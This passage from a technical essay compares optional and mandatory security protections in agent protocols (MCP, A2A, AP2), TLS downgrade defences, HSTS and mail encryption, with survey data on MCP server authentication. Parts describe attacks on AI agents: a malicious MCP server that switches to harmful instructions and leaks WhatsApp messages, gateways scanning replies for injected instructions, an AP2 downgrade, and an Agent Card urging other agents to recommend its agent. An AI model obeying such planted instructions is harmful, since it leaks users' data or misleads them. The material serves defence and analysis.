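MCP left a gap by making it only a SHOULD for issuers to send the identifier, and FAPI closes it by making this a requirement. FAPI could be stricter because it was written for banks and their partners, which can afford to replace an authorization server that lacks the feature. MCP has to work with the servers people already have.

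Someone still has to require products to follow a profile. In 2017 the UK's competition regulator ordered nine large banks to let customers share account data with other companies through a common standard, and the security rules for that standard drew on FAPI. Authorities in Australia and Brazil also built their data-sharing schemes on FAPI. The OpenID Foundation provides tests, so a bank or regulator can check a product against the profile rather than rely on the maker's description.

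FAPI mostly controls who can access an account and does not limit how much they may spend. Under a separate arrangement in the British scheme, a customer can authorise a company to take repeated payments up to a maximum amount, and the bank must refuse any payment above it. An AI agent could not exceed that limit by ignoring its instructions, because the bank enforces it.

A profile for purchasing agents could combine the two approaches, with signed Agent Cards and FAPI's tokens for identity and a spending cap enforced by whoever holds the money. Ordinary MCP and A2A products could continue without it. It would be hard to decide which agents need the profile, since a general assistant may search for a recipe and then buy a plane ticket.

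### Gateways

A company can also put a gateway between its agents and the servers they use, so that every request passes through one program that the company controls. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, compares this to a network firewall. When an agent tries to use a tool, the gateway goes through these checks in order:

1. It refuses if the tool is on a list of prohibited tools.
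2. If the company has listed permitted tools, it refuses any tool that is not among them.
3. If the tool is on a list of sensitive tools, it asks for approval. It refuses if the answer is no, if the answer has not arrived, or if the company has set up no way to ask.
4. It refuses if the agent has used up its allowance of calls.

The gateway then forwards the request and searches the reply for passwords, personal data and text meant to give the agent new instructions. It also records every decision. Each component has to fail closed, so an error in the gateway blocks the action.

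This puts human approval outside the agent. A model tricked into buying something cannot skip approval, as long as it has no other route to the shop. The company can also apply one policy to agents from several makers, whatever defaults the makers chose.

The draft's defaults, however, are much weaker than its principles. Safety is still optional, but the option is now in the gateway's settings instead of the protocol. Microsoft describes a system in which unknown agents can't use tools until someone grants them access. But the list of permitted tools starts empty, and an empty list allows every tool. The list of sensitive tools also starts empty, so the gateway requires no approvals until someone adds tools to that list.

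Gateways also depend on the protocol, since its mandatory rules can make safety easier to enforce from outside. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol began requiring each HTTP request to name its method and tool in a header, so that a gateway can route or limit requests without reading their bodies. Servers reject a request if its header and body don't match. Otherwise, an agent could name a harmless tool in the header and call a dangerous one in the body.

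A gateway that reads messages must be able to decrypt them, and schools and companies wanted a similar ability from HTTP/2. If the gateway removes a password from a signed reply, the signature no longer matches. Designers who want messages encrypted and signed end to end will therefore clash with security teams that want to inspect them. A network gateway also misses traffic between an application and a local server on the same computer, because that traffic does not pass through it.

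### The NSA's guidance of May 2026

The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises organisations that use MCP, especially for sensitive work. The agency compares MCP with early web protocols, which also gave developers a lot of freedom and little guidance on security. It concludes that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

According to the NSA, many products have no authentication, and many that have it don't distinguish between permission to read data and permission to change or delete it. After a user approves a server, it may also gain new functions or access to more data without a new request for consent. In one demonstration, researchers built a malicious server that gave harmless instructions when a user installed it and switched to harmful ones after its second use. It then got the user's application to reveal WhatsApp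 messages through a separate, trusted server.

Most of the agency's recommendations are things an organisation can do without waiting for a new version of MCP:

- Group tools by the sensitivity of their data, and run servers locally when the data is private.
- Send outgoing connections through a filtering proxy, a kind of gateway that permits only listed destinations.
- Run each tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach.
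- Add signatures and expiry times to sensitive messages.
- Log every use of a tool, and scan the network for MCP servers without authentication.

The agency is more cautious than Microsoft about gateways that understand MCP. It says they are still maturing and may offer only partial protection, so organisations should take care when using them with sensitive data.

The NSA's guidance strongly supports enforcement outside the protocol, but not as a substitute for a better standard. The agency calls for clearer specifications alongside better code and testing, and says security has to cover the whole system, starting with the protocol's design. Some of its criticism predates the July 2026 release, which removed MCP's own session identifiers, one of the things the agency feared an attacker could hijack. Authorization remained optional in that release.

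### Buyers and regulators

An organisation that follows the NSA's advice can make it a condition of purchase. A hospital could refuse to buy any agent that does not log its actions, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to add logging even though MCP does not require it. Large buyers can influence a whole market this way, because suppliers often prefer to maintain one version of a product. Small businesses and households usually have to accept what the supplier offers.

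A company that runs a purchasing agent may insist on a spending cap to protect its own budget, but it has less reason to pay for protections that mainly benefit the shops and agents it deals with. In British banking, a regulator could impose common rules on both sides because it knew which banks to address. But anyone can publish an MCP server or an A2A agent, often from another country, so a regulator would first have to decide who is responsible for each one.

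## Can negotiation be made safe?

One argument for mandatory protections is that attackers can tamper with a negotiation. If designers can prevent this, two programs that share a strong mode will use it, and a weak mode kept for older partners does them less harm. TLS's designers have repaired its handshake several times since SSL 3.0. The repairs now work well against an attacker on the network path, but each depends on something the attacker must not be able to break or avoid.

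### A check that uses the handshake's own keys

The Finished check fails if an attacker can break the key exchange that supplies its keys and then forge its tags, as in Logjam.

The tags also depend on a hash function, which reduces a message of any length to a short value. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 used the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which an attacker may be able to find two different messages with the same value. Alashwali and Rasmussen include a theoretical attack, SLOTH, that uses this weakness. The attacker changes the opening messages without changing their hash, so the tags match even though the records differ.

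*Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) identifies when the check protects a TLS 1.2 client. One sufficient condition is that the client accepts only strong key exchanges and algorithms, whatever the server supports. The check therefore works best when the client has already removed the weak options an attacker would want.

### A signal that marks a retry

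The Finished check covers a single handshake, so it could not detect POODLE, in which browsers retried failed connections with an older version. In 2015 the IETF published a repair for this, RFC 7507. It works as follows:

1. A client tries to connect with its newest version, and the attempt fails.
2. The client retries with an older version and adds a special entry to its list of ciphersuites. The entry does not stand for any real ciphersuite. It only marks the connection as a retry.
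3. A server that supports a newer version than the one offered sees the entry and refuses the connection.
4. An old server doesn't recognise the entry, ignores it and connects as usual.

An attacker who blocks the first attempt can then cause an outage but not a downgrade. Removing the entry from the list would change the handshake, and the Finished check should detect that change.

Only clients that fall back to an older version need the signal, and it works only if both the client and the server support it. It also relies on the older version's Finished check. Bhargavan and colleagues point out that an attacker who can break that check, as in Logjam, can defeat the signal too.

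### Signing the whole exchange

Before TLS 1.3, the server's signature left out the client's list of modes and the chosen ciphersuite. In TLS 1.3, the server signs a hash of the whole handshake up to that point, including the client's original offer.

Suppose a client offers "strong, weak" and an attacker deletes "strong". The server then signs a record that contains only "weak". The client checks the signature against its own record, which contains both modes, and stops because they don't match. Breaking a weak key exchange doesn't help the attacker, because the server signs with the long-term key from its certificate.

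The client must still refuse weak signature and hash algorithms, since TLS negotiates those too. The protection mainly benefits the client, because a server gets the equivalent assurance only if the client signs the handshake with its own key, which web browsers rarely do.

Designers also have to define the whole exchange carefully. A TLS 1.3 server can ask a client to start again with a different set of Diffie-Hellman numbers. In draft 10 of the standard, the hash restarted at that point, so the signature did not cover the first offer. An attacker could insert such a request and push the two sides to a less preferred set. The next draft continued the hash across the restart. Alashwali and Rasmussen classify the result of the attack as weakened rather than broken security, because no set allowed by TLS 1.3 was known to be broken.

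### The marker in the server's random value

A signature that exists only in TLS 1.3 cannot protect a connection that has already dropped to TLS 1.2. Bhargavan and colleagues worked with the TLS designers on a fix, which went into draft 11. Every TLS server sends a random value in its first reply, and they proposed including the highest version the server supports in that value.

The final standard uses a slightly different form. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but negotiates an older version replaces the last eight bytes of the 32-byte random value with a fixed pattern. A client that offered TLS 1.3 ends the connection if it finds the pattern, because the pattern shows that both sides support the newer version. An older client treats the pattern as ordinary random data and continues. Paul Kocher's hidden pattern in SSL 3.0 had worked similarly.

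The marker works because a TLS 1.2 server that uses Diffie-Hellman signs the random value containing it, so an attacker cannot remove it unnoticed. The older RSA key exchange has no such signature, so the marker gives no reliable protection there. Clients and servers that still allow RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2 therefore have a gap that is closed in TLS 1.3.

Bhargavan and colleagues also proved that an attacker's chance of success in n sessions of TLS 1.3 with these repairs is at most n²/2^193, plus the chances of breaking a strong hash function or forging a strong signature. The first term covers the possibility that two sessions get the same random value from the server, 24 bytes (192 bits) of which are still unpredictable. With 2^40 sessions, about a trillion, this term is only 2^-113, so in practice an attacker would have to break the hash function or forge a signature.

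### Remembering that a site uses encryption

None of these repairs helps if the client never starts a TLS handshake. Mail servers send their requests for encryption in plain text, so an attacker can corrupt them. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite a survey that found evidence of such corruption affecting more than 41,000 mail servers. Web browsers had a similar problem, because when a user typed an address without `https://`, the browser tried plain HTTP first and an attacker could keep the connection on HTTP.

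HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which the IETF standardised in 2012, lets a site instruct a browser during an HTTPS visit to use only HTTPS for a stated period, often a year. The browser stores the instruction and, until the period ends, changes every HTTP address for the site to HTTPS before it sends anything. It also prevents the user from bypassing certificate errors. The browser ignores the instruction if it arrives over plain HTTP, since an attacker could have written it.

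This does not protect a browser's first visit to a site, when it has no stored record of the site. Browser makers therefore ship a preload list of sites that must always use HTTPS. Google maintains the list for Chrome, and other major browsers use lists based on it. A site's owner has to ask to join, and leaving can take months because the change has to reach users through browser updates. If the owner cannot keep HTTPS working on every part of a listed site, visitors will be unable to reach the parts where it fails.

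HSTS lets a site's owner make HTTPS mandatory for that site. An attacker can't remove this requirement during negotiation because the browser has already stored it before connecting. But HSTS only requires HTTPS, so the browser and server still negotiate the TLS version and ciphersuite in the handshake.

### What downgrade resilience means

Bhargavan and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply to any protocol with several modes. Each side starts with a configuration, which lists what it supports and prefers. A function called Nego takes both configurations and gives the mode the two sides would choose if nobody interfered. In the earlier example:

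- Nego("strong, weak"; "strong, weak") = strong
- Nego("strong, weak"; "weak") = weak

A downgrade occurs when a client or server completes a connection with a real partner in a mode other than the one Nego gives. A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of causing this. Few protocols can protect every pair of configurations, so each comes with a statement of which pairs it protects.

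In the second line of the example, the weak mode is the correct result. The definition therefore covers protections that an attacker removes, but not those that a partner declines or that both sides leave turned off. If a shopping agent offers to wait for human approval and the seller's agent does not support it, a perfectly secure negotiation will correctly end with no approval step.

Downgrade security mainly requires that the check on the negotiation rely on something the attacker cannot break even after forcing the weakest mode offered, such as a strong signature key that the other side already trusts. If both sides enable a mode that is "entirely insecure", no cryptographic check can keep an attacker from using it. The table shows how several protocols measured up to the definition of downgrade security.

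| Protocol | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SSH version 2, when the client logs in with a key | Remote login | Secure. Both sides sign every message that determines the mode. |
| IKEv2 | Virtual private networks | Not secure in general, though careful configuration avoids the problem. |
| ZRTP | Encrypted internet calls | Not secure. The check leaves out part of the opening exchange. |
| TLS 1.0 to 1.2 | Web and mail | Not secure if the check can depend on a weak mode. |
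| TLS 1.3, draft 10 | Web and mail | Secure for the ciphersuite, but not for the version. |
| TLS 1.3, draft 11 | Web and mail | Secure for the client when both sides use the repairs. |

The SSH result is the most encouraging for supporters of optional features. A client that insists on strong signatures and has the server's genuine key is protected even if the server supports weak modes. Bhargavan and colleagues proved more generally that in a downgrade-secure protocol, a weak mode does no harm if the two sides would never choose it themselves.

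However, that result assumes the good modes stay secure while the weak ones are available. DROWN broke this assumption, and protecting the negotiation would not have helped. The proofs for TLS 1.3 also assume a server doesn't use the same RSA key for signing and encryption.

Researchers are now applying the same idea to encryption that should resist quantum computers. *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) considers two devices that can use an established key exchange, a quantum-resistant one, or a hybrid of the two, which ranks as the strongest. The responding device returns its own list of options and its choice with a confirmation tag, which the other device verifies. The paper assumes that another mechanism has already established the devices' identities, so this check also depends on authentication.

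### How MCP clients choose a version

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now includes a version in each request instead of using a handshake, so the client and server have no handshake records to compare. MCP's *Versioning and Compatibility* calls versions from July 2026 onwards "modern" and earlier ones "legacy". A client that supports both has to work out which kind of server it has reached.

Over HTTP, the client sends a modern request and, if the server returns an error, reads the error's contents. If only a modern server would send that error, such as one listing supported versions, the client stays with the modern rules and retries with a version from the list. After any other error, the client assumes the server is a legacy one and starts the old handshake. If necessary, it can fall back to an older connection method that MCP has deprecated. With a local server, the client first asks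 for the server's versions and capabilities, and falls back if it gets an unrecognised error or no answer.

An MCP client SHOULD remember the result of checking a server, and MAY keep it after a restart. This resembles HSTS but has a different purpose. A browser with an HSTS instruction refuses to connect without HTTPS, while an MCP client whose stored result stops working checks the server again.

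Developers can narrow these choices. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to the beta of its TypeScript library written before the July revision was final, describes three settings for clients:

| Setting | What the client does | With a server that supports only legacy versions |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy (the default in the beta) | Starts with the old handshake | Connects |
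| Auto | Tries the modern rules first | Falls back and connects |
| Pinned | Uses one modern version | Stops with an error |

The library defaults to the legacy protocol, so developers can update the library without changing the messages their programs send. They have to opt in to the newer protocol. The library's standard HTTP server code accepts both kinds of client by default, but an operator can set it to reject legacy ones.

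In the auto setting, the MCP library's client falls back to a legacy version unless it recognises a modern server. However, it returns an error if the network fails or an HTTP server doesn't answer in time, whereas the browsers affected by POODLE tried an older version after a failed connection. The client does fall back when a local server doesn't answer, because some old servers never respond to requests they don't recognise. Developers can make auto fail closed by leaving all legacy versions off the client's version list.

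Falling back to an older MCP version does not necessarily remove a protection. In the beta, once a developer enables the July 2026 authorization checks, including the comparison of issuers, they apply to connections using both older and newer versions. However, a client could use the newest version without these checks if its developer has not enabled them.

### What TLS already protects

When a remote MCP or A2A connection uses HTTPS, TLS encrypts everything the two programs send, including version numbers, lists of extensions and error messages, and detects changes to it. If the client verifies the server's certificate, someone on the network path cannot edit a version number or forge a rejection without defeating TLS. Agent protocols therefore benefit from the repairs to the TLS handshake without repeating them. Local MCP servers that use standard input and output don't have TLS, but their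 messages never cross a network.

TLS protects a message only as far as the program at the other end of the connection. In the flight-booking example, TLS can protect both the assistant's connection to the travel agent and the travel agent's connection to the airline. But it does not show the assistant which version or protections the travel agent and the airline agreed on.

Companies that inspect traffic place a proxy between the client and the server, which splits the connection in two. The client negotiates with the proxy, and the proxy negotiates separately with the server. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite measurements in which 10% to 40% of such connections offered cryptography already known to be broken. A gateway that checks agents' actions could have the same problem if its TLS settings are poor, so operators need to secure both connections.

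### A downgrade in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an AI agent pay on a user's behalf. The user approves a signed record, called a mandate, that states what the agent may buy or how much it may pay. AP2 is an extension to the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which shopping and merchant agents use to exchange messages. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added payments while the user is away and defences against someone reusing a mandate.

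*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to this version and rates eight as high risk. One of the eight is a downgrade of the AP2 extension, which can happen when a client does not check that the extension's identifier exactly matches the one it expects. An attacker who can interfere with discovery may then direct the client to an endpoint that supports only version 0.1. The purchase goes ahead without the newer defences, and neither the shopper nor the merchant notices.

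Later signature checks don't reveal the substitution because it happens before anyone signs anything. The signatures are genuine, but they don't cover the choice of version. SSL and TLS had the same kind of weakness when a server's signature left out the ciphersuite. Aviv and colleagues recommend that clients compare the identifier exactly with a fixed value or rely on a signed Agent Card. If the identifier doesn't match, the client should abandon the purchase instead of falling back.

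No complete public AP2 system existed to test, so Aviv and colleagues built their own. They showed that the downgrade is possible when a client compares identifiers loosely, but did not measure how many real products compare them this way. They also assumed in their risk scores that a product has no defences. Their automated scanner found the flaw in all five runs when it read the source code and configuration, but in only two of five when it tested a running agent.

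OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, also includes protocol downgrade in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, under insecure communication between agents. It recommends that developers specify in advance which versions they allow and reject attempts to use a weaker one. Both this advice and the AP2 remedy set a local rule for the lowest acceptable mode, like the pinned setting in the MCP library.

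### Removing PKCE from a login

OAuth also has a documented downgrade attack, which removes the protection that PKCE gives authorization codes. Some authorization servers support PKCE but don't require it, and apply it only if the first request contains a value the client calculates from its secret. If an attacker removes that value, the server treats the login as one without PKCE and issues a code that isn't tied to the client's secret. This may let the attacker insert a stolen code into a login.

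RFC 9700, the IETF's January 2025 security guidance for OAuth, requires authorization servers to prevent PKCE downgrade attacks. If a client reveals a secret at the end of the exchange but the server received no value calculated from it at the start, the server must refuse to issue a token. The server can detect this mismatch without requiring PKCE for everyone.

MCP requires clients to refuse an authorization server that does not announce PKCE. This client-side rule covers servers that lack PKCE, while the server-side rule covers requests that lost it in transit.

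### The anti-downgrade check in MCPS

Sharif's MCPS draft includes a check modelled on the Finished message in TLS. It uses signatures, however, so it does not depend on a key from the same negotiation. After the client and server have exchanged their opening messages, they go through these steps:

1. Each side puts the contents of the client's offer and the server's reply into a standard form and computes a hash over both.
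2. Each side signs the hash with its private key and sends the result.
3. Each side compares the other's hash with its own and verifies the signature.
4. If the hashes differ, the connection ends.

MCPS allows only one signature algorithm, so an attacker can't force the use of a weaker one. This also means that replacing the algorithm would require a new version of MCPS. The signature is only as trustworthy as the credential behind it, and the MCPS draft gives the lowest trust level to any agent that vouches for itself.

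The check takes place between two programs that both use MCPS. If a server's reply does not mention MCPS, the client either continues without it or disconnects, depending on the minimum trust level its operator has set. An operator who wants MCPS on every connection must therefore set a minimum.

MCPS has no official standing. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and the IETF's page for Sharif's first version listed it as an individual submission with no intended status as an IETF publication. The "Standards Track" label at the top of the draft reflects the author's aim. A revision dated 21 August 2026, due to expire in February 2027, still places the check after MCP's old opening handshake, so it would need further changes to work with current MCP connections.

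## Are optional protections used, and are mandates obeyed?

Measurements give supporters of optional protections reason to doubt that operators will switch on the ones they need, and supporters of mandates reason to doubt that developers will obey them. Surveys of mail servers and domain names go back more than ten years, while those of AI agents are much newer and mostly cover what an outsider can reach over the internet.

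### How uptake multiplies

An optional protection works only when both ends support it. If 80% of clients and 60% of servers supported an option and they met at random, 48% of pairs (0.8 × 0.6) could use it, even though most products on each side had it. The share could rise to 60% if clients with the option tended to contact servers that also had it, or fall to 40% if they tended to contact servers without it.

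The shares multiply again when a task passes through several agents. If a chain has five links, each independently protected with probability 0.9, the whole chain is protected 59% of the time (0.9^5). To protect the whole chain 90% of the time, each link would need a probability of about 0.98. If every link relied on the option in the first example, which only 48% of pairs can use, about 2.5% of chains would have it on every link.

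These percentages are invented, and real links are rarely independent, since a company that runs several will probably protect all or none of them. Even so, a survey of only clients or only servers can make an option look more useful than it is.

### Mail encryption

A mail server sending a message to another can request a switch to TLS with the STARTTLS command, which the IETF first standardised for mail in 1999. In *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) measured its use in more than a year of connections to and from Gmail, and on the mail servers of the million most popular websites.

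Between January 2014 and April 2015, the share of Gmail's mail that was encrypted rose from 52% to 80% for outgoing messages and from 33% to 60% for incoming ones. Much of the growth came in jumps. Over three weeks in May 2014, the outgoing share rose from 47% to 71%, probably because Yahoo and Outlook turned on STARTTLS. A few large companies could therefore protect a great deal of mail without any change to the standard.

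Smaller operators were further behind. On 26 April 2015, Durumeric and colleagues contacted the mail servers of 792,494 domains and found that 82% supported STARTTLS. Of those, only 35% let a sender verify the server's identity. Two of the three most popular mail programs did not encrypt messages by default, which the researchers thought partly explained the low uptake.

Data from Durumeric and colleagues also show a drawback of failing open. In October 2014, the encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing mail dropped from 73% to 50% within days, reaching its lowest point on the day POODLE became public. The researchers suspect that administrators misconfigured their servers while trying to disable SSL 3.0. Mail that could no longer be encrypted went out in plain text, so senders and recipients had no obvious sign of a problem.

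The figure of more than 41,000 mail servers affected by corrupted encryption requests, across 193 countries, also comes from this study. The corruption forced messages to Gmail into plain text, which anyone listening on the network path could read. It affected more than 20% of messages to Gmail in seven countries, and 96% in Tunisia. Durumeric and colleagues traced the corruption to equipment on the network, but the counts are not enough to establish who configured it or why.

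Google has since reported encrypting more than 90% of Gmail's traffic in both directions. But uptake can also fall. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses data from the network company Cloudflare, reports that 77% of the mail Cloudflare forwarded that quarter was encrypted in transit, down from 93% a year earlier.

Part of the recent drop came from a shift to IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. In September 2026, 44% of the mail forwarded over IPv6 was encrypted, compared with 92% over the older IPv4. IPv6's share of this mail had risen from 16% in June to 39%. If that share had stayed at its June level, about 85% of September's mail would have been encrypted, instead of about 74%. These figures cover one company's forwarding service, so they may not reflect mail in general.

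### DNSSEC and MTA-STS

To deliver a message, a mail server must look up the recipient's mail server in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. An attacker who falsifies the answer can redirect the message. Durumeric and colleagues found 14,600 public DNS servers that gave false addresses for Gmail's mail servers. Even in Slovakia, the worst case, only 0.08% of messages to Gmail passed through an impostor server.

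DNSSEC protects the domain name directory with signatures. The owner of a domain has to sign its entries, and the program that looks them up has to check the signatures. In 2015, fewer than 0.6% of .com and .net domains used DNSSEC. By the mid-2020s, the share for .com was still about 5%, while roughly a third of internet users relied on lookup services that checked signatures. Uptake was much higher under the Dutch and Swedish national domains, whose registries had offered discounts for signed domains.

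MTA-STS, which the IETF standardised in 2018, lets a domain's owner make encryption compulsory for incoming mail. It works like HSTS for websites:

1. The owner publishes a policy at an HTTPS address, listing the domain's mail servers, and adds a DNS entry announcing that the policy exists.
2. A sending server that supports MTA-STS fetches the policy and stores it for the period the policy states.
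3. If the policy is in "enforce" mode, the sender refuses to deliver a message unless it can set up TLS with a listed server that has a valid certificate.

In "testing" mode, the sender can report failures but still delivers the message. An owner can therefore find mistakes before they cost any mail.

MTA-STS lets domain owners require TLS for incoming mail, which STARTTLS alone does not, but adopting it is optional. Surveys up to 2025 generally found that about 1% of domains or fewer had an MTA-STS policy. The share of mail covered is larger, because Gmail and Outlook.com publish policies and also follow those of other domains. The benefit is hard for a small operator to see, because mail already arrives without a policy and a mistake in one can stop it arriving.

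### Why IPv6 stopped requiring IPsec

IPsec encrypts and authenticates individual packets of internet traffic, so it can protect any application without changes to the application. When the IETF designed IPv6 in the 1990s, it required every full implementation to include IPsec, though no connection had to use it. Many products left it out anyway, and in 2011 the IETF reduced the requirement to a recommendation (a "SHOULD") in RFC 6434, its list of requirements for IPv6 devices.

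RFC 6434 gives several reasons for no longer requiring IPv6 devices to support IPsec. Applications were already using other protections, such as TLS and SSH, which IPsec was unlikely to displace, and no single method suited every case. Some devices, such as small sensors, had too little computing power to justify full IPsec, and others ran so few applications that a simpler method was enough.

The old mandate required IPsec but only recommended a way for two devices to agree on keys automatically. Without one, someone had to enter matching keys on both devices by hand, which is manageable for two offices of one company but not for millions of strangers. A product could therefore meet the requirement and still be unable to protect most of its connections.

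Products also lost nothing by ignoring the rule that IPv6 devices must support IPsec. A device without IPsec could still exchange ordinary packets with every other device, so its customers had little reason to complain. QUIC's requirement for TLS 1.3 has been easier to enforce because a product without it cannot connect at all. An agent protocol that required spending caps but let agents without them trade normally would repeat the mistake made with IPsec.

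### How many MCP servers have no authentication?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest academic scan, reported in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each an opening MCP message and kept the 7,973 that answered like a live MCP server. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one false match.

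| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 41% without authentication matches the share in the smaller scan that Sharif cites. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, and most seemed to be tests or demonstrations, so the 41% does not measure how many servers were leaking secrets. But one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, addresses and phone numbers. Its operator had meant it for internal use and left it without authentication by mistake. Schiller warned about this kind of spread beyond a protected network in 2002.

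*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study by one independent researcher, reports a higher figure, with 91.8% of tested MCP servers having no OAuth. The researcher found 640 servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. Some of the servers without OAuth still had authentication, using fixed tokens or keys. In the only run that counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all, 106 of 464 (23%) fell into that group.

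Padilla also left out servers that responded to first contact with an authentication error. Servers that use OAuth normally respond this way, so the study probably missed many that would have lowered the 91.8%. Many of the 464 servers in that run also seem to have been temporary, since 193 were unreachable three days later.

Hosting companies may matter more than individual operators. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 servers from two public directories and reached 76. Smithery, a commercial platform, hosted 56 of these.

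| Response | Hosted by Smithery | Hosted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for credentials | 53 | 10 |
| Open to anyone | 0 | 7 |
| Connection failed | 3 | 3 |

Smithery put an OAuth login in front of every server it hosted, so operators got authentication without setting it up. Sohail acknowledges that people who choose such a platform may also care more about security. The sample is small and, according to the paper, was measured in June 2025. Still, the pattern resembles the jump in mail encryption after Yahoo and Outlook acted, when a company's decision also protected many people who hadn't chosen the protection themselves.

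Authentication also makes servers harder to study. Sohail planned to check the servers' tool descriptions for hidden malicious instructions, but could check only the seven servers that didn't require authentication, all of which passed. Checking the others requires credentials, so a company that wants to inspect a server's tools before connecting may have to sign up first.

### Do servers follow MCP's token rules?

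Having OAuth does not guarantee that a server uses it properly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers on which they could complete a login, and every one had at least one flaw. These were the most common:

| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone could register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Login could omit PKCE or use its weak form | 81 |
| Approval page did not show the user the return address | 72 |
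| Server accepted a return address that did not match the registered one | 28 |

According to Zhou and colleagues, MCP has required authorization servers to follow OAuth 2.1, and clients to use PKCE, since March 2025. About a year later, 68% of the tested servers still allowed logins without PKCE's full protection. They think many developers built only what products needed to connect and left out checks whose absence ordinary users wouldn't notice. They also want the MCP specification to state more firmly that servers must enforce PKCE.

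Some of the practices in the table do not violate a mandate. MCP allows clients to register themselves, so a server with open registration may be following the rules and still leave its users exposed. The requirement to display the return address appears in MCP's rules for a newer registration method, which these servers may not have used.

The sample was also selective. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that allowed automatic registration and had to exclude 316 because of strict company access controls, so the remaining servers may be weaker than average. But MCP did not create the problem. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, in which PKCE downgrades worked against 43% of those that supported PKCE.

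MCP's main token rule of June 2025 requires servers to reject tokens meant for another server. None of these scans measured how many servers comply. Compliance is hard for an outsider to test because the tester needs a valid token for one service and permission to try it on another. Even full compliance would not protect the 41% of servers with no authentication.

Some failures start in the development kits that programmers use to build servers. *MCPGuard* (2026) looked for places where MCP kits depart from the specification, then tested 32 public servers run by Google, Microsoft, Adobe and others. All 32 accepted two incorrectly formatted values during the opening handshake. In a test of 21 of these servers, 15 rejected a data request containing a badly formed identifier. The format errors are minor compared with a missing login, but they show how one omission in a shared kit can spread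 to many companies' products.

A kit can also turn a requirement into a setting. In text dated 1 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol guide to the beta of its TypeScript library describes several of that month's new authorization requirements as "SDK-level opt-ins", SDK being another name for a development kit. To conform, a developer had to do the following:

- Pass the issuer from the authorization server's response to the library, so that the library could compare it with its record.
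- Store each credential together with the name of the authorization server that issued it.
- Save the details the client had found about the authorization server, so that they were still available when the user returned from signing in.

A fourth requirement covered cases where a token lacks a needed permission. According to the guide, the beta library handled these by default unless the developer chose to handle them separately. The finished library may behave differently.

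### Agent Cards in use

A2A is newer and has far fewer public examples. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards, or about one per 116,000. The count misses agents that companies use privately. The paper does not report how many of the 310 cards had a signature.

The only figure on signatures comes from *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*, a small survey by Pico dated 9 May 2026. It covered 17 cards from other publishers and one of Pico's own. None of the 17 had a signature, and six declared no authentication. Pico designed the grading system and sells a service that addresses these weaknesses, so the grades deserve less weight than the counts. The sample is too small to establish a rate for A2A as a whole, but it is consistent with the concern that publishers will skip signing when it is only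 a MAY.

Publishers have also had trouble with the card's mandatory parts. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), an August report produced with AI from public data, found cards from 65 of the 22,341 organisations in its catalogue. Only ten of the 65 had a card that a client following the specification could read. Others put information in the wrong format or published the card at the wrong address.

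API Evangelist attributes this mainly to a lack of feedback. A company can publish a card without any program checking it, and nobody tells the company if clients cannot read it. Organisations with otherwise good technical practices did worse than average because they had adopted A2A early and not updated their cards. A mandatory signature would probably face the same problem unless clients rejected unsigned cards and told publishers why.

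A correctly signed card can still be misleading. Two people independently reviewed the 310 cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected and, after discussing their disagreements, classed 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card contained a sentence telling other agents to make its agent their top recommendation for certain tasks, and a signature would have confirmed only that the publisher wrote that sentence.

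### A comparison of three agent protocols

*The Security Dichotomy in Agent Communication Protocols*, by Louck, Stulman and Dvir, compares A2A with two other agent protocols, ACP and CORAL. The article appears on the website of CoralOS, a company with an interest in CORAL. It summarises their November 2025 paper from Ariel University in Israel, *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*.

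The researchers looked for 14 kinds of weakness. They counted each confirmed weakness as one point and each partial weakness as half a point, so a lower score is better.

| Protocol | Confirmed | Partial | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 5 | 4 | 7 | Tests of the official server |
| ACP | 6 | 6 | 9 | Tests of a simulation |
| A2A | 12 | 0 | 12 | Review of published literature |

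The scores are a poor basis for ranking the protocols because they rest on very different kinds of evidence. A live server can lower its score by passing a test, while a review of documents can count a missing rule as a weakness even if most products have the protection. According to the article, A2A had no public reference software to test, although A2A had been an open-source project since April 2025. The scoring also treats every weakness as equally serious.

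ACP supports signed messages and mutual TLS but requires neither. Its protection was strong with strict settings, but products that used only some of the options were much more exposed. A buyer could therefore learn little about a product's security just from knowing that it supports ACP.

CORAL's design requires a program to present a secret key before reading a session's messages, but the official server did not check the key. In every trial, an attacker who knew the session's identifier could connect with a made-up key. The server did block every attempt to alter or replay messages, and it kept separate sessions apart in all 50 trials.

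## What can a mandatory rule in a protocol enforce?

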